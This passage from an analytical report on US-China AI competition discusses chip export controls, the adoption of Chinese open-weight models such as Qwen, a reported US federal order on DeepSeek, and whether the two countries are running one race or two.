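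Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. A commentary in Fortune (2025) said that the controls had "barely slowed China down" and had hurt the United States, and that Washington should drop them and compete through innovation. An article in Asia Times (2026) argued for keeping them on military grounds. It said that the United States probably can't out-manufacture China whatever it does, so it needs better weapons to make up for having fewer, and those require better chips. Han Feizi shares that view of American industry but recommends retreat.

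The *Fortune* verdict fits the models better than the chips. China's shortage of computing power is large, and the controls on chipmaking tools are one reason Huawei can't make up the difference. It is harder to say how much of the shortage is due to the controls and how much to capital and inexperience. The case for the controls now depends on how useful the extra computing power will be, since it has not given the United States a long lead in published models. If future progress requires much larger training runs, or millions of AI agents working at once, the shortage could hurt China far more than it has so far.

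### Who uses the Chinese models

Open weights make the most difference in adoption, because a company can use a Chinese model without sending any data to China. Axios reported in July 2026 that companies were moving from expensive models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3 appeared. According to Asia Society, four of the six most popular models in April were Chinese on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads, and developers had built more than 180,000 variants of them. Chatham House names Airbnb as one American company that relies on Qwen.

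The 700 million downloads could represent far fewer users, because one company may download a model hundreds of times as it sets up new machines, and another may download it once and never use it. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch often, while a large company that has settled on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can buy it directly and never appear in the ranking. Chatham House also repeats a venture capitalist's figure of 80% for the use of Chinese models, but it isn't clear what the 80% is a share of. The evidence is enough to show that Chinese models lead among open-weight ones and have customers in the United States, but not that most American companies have switched to them.

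Size also limits adoption. Many Qwen models are small enough to install on a company's own machines, and the smallest run on laptops and phones. Asia Society says leading open models are usually this small, but the ones that rival the American leaders are not. The newest Chinese models are approaching several trillion parameters, according to the Brookings discussion. Storing two trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 25 H100s, leaving none for running the model. Most customers will rent such a model from a cloud company, and Goujon and colleagues rate the G7+ as dominant in cloud services.

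Governments can also limit adoption. An editorial in Chinese state media refers to a US order of October 2026 to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. No official notice of the order has turned up, so its terms are uncertain. Most importantly, it may cover only DeepSeek's app and online service, which send users' data to the company, or it may also cover copies of the weights that agencies run on their own machines. An order to federal agencies would not in itself stop a private company such as Airbnb from using a Chinese model.

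In a *New York Times* article, Jason Hsu argues that a broader American ban would be a mistake. He wants the United States and its allies to release their own open-weight models on a dependable schedule, so that anyone who builds on one can count on a successor. Unlike a ban, his proposal addresses the reason people choose Chinese models. It would also require American companies to give away something they now sell.

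### One race or two?

Some writers think the question of who leads is badly framed. An article in Fortune (2026) says the United States and China are running parallel races, shaped by different costs and customers. Time's *How China Caught Up on AI* describes the United States as chasing breakthroughs while China bets on scale and adoption. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the German broadcaster DW that China was "certainly not" pursuing a strategy of AI dominance. He thinks it will gain influence by filling the gaps the United States leaves as it withdraws from international institutions. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces China's approach to AI to its long-standing habit of treating science as a means of economic development and state-building.

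People with a commercial interest in the idea of a single race also promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI sold training data to AI developers and stood to gain if Washington agreed.

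The United States is in the better position to reach AGI first. Chan told the House committee that it would have a decisive advantage if the competition were only about computing power and being first to AGI. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* adds that China is short of the talent needed for repeated breakthroughs, since researchers have rarely, if ever, won major international AI awards for work done at Chinese institutions. But awards often come many years after the work, so they are a poor guide to Chinese laboratories' current work. If the goal is instead to get AI into as many factories, phones and foreign governments as possible, a cheap model that is three months behind may do just as well as the best one, and China's strength in energy and devices matters more.

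Still, the two races overlap. Moonshot and Anthropic sell to some of the same developers, and if Marcus is right about the market's reaction to Kimi K3, American investors also think the races overlap. Chinese companies can take revenue from the American companies spending the most on AGI without reaching it first.
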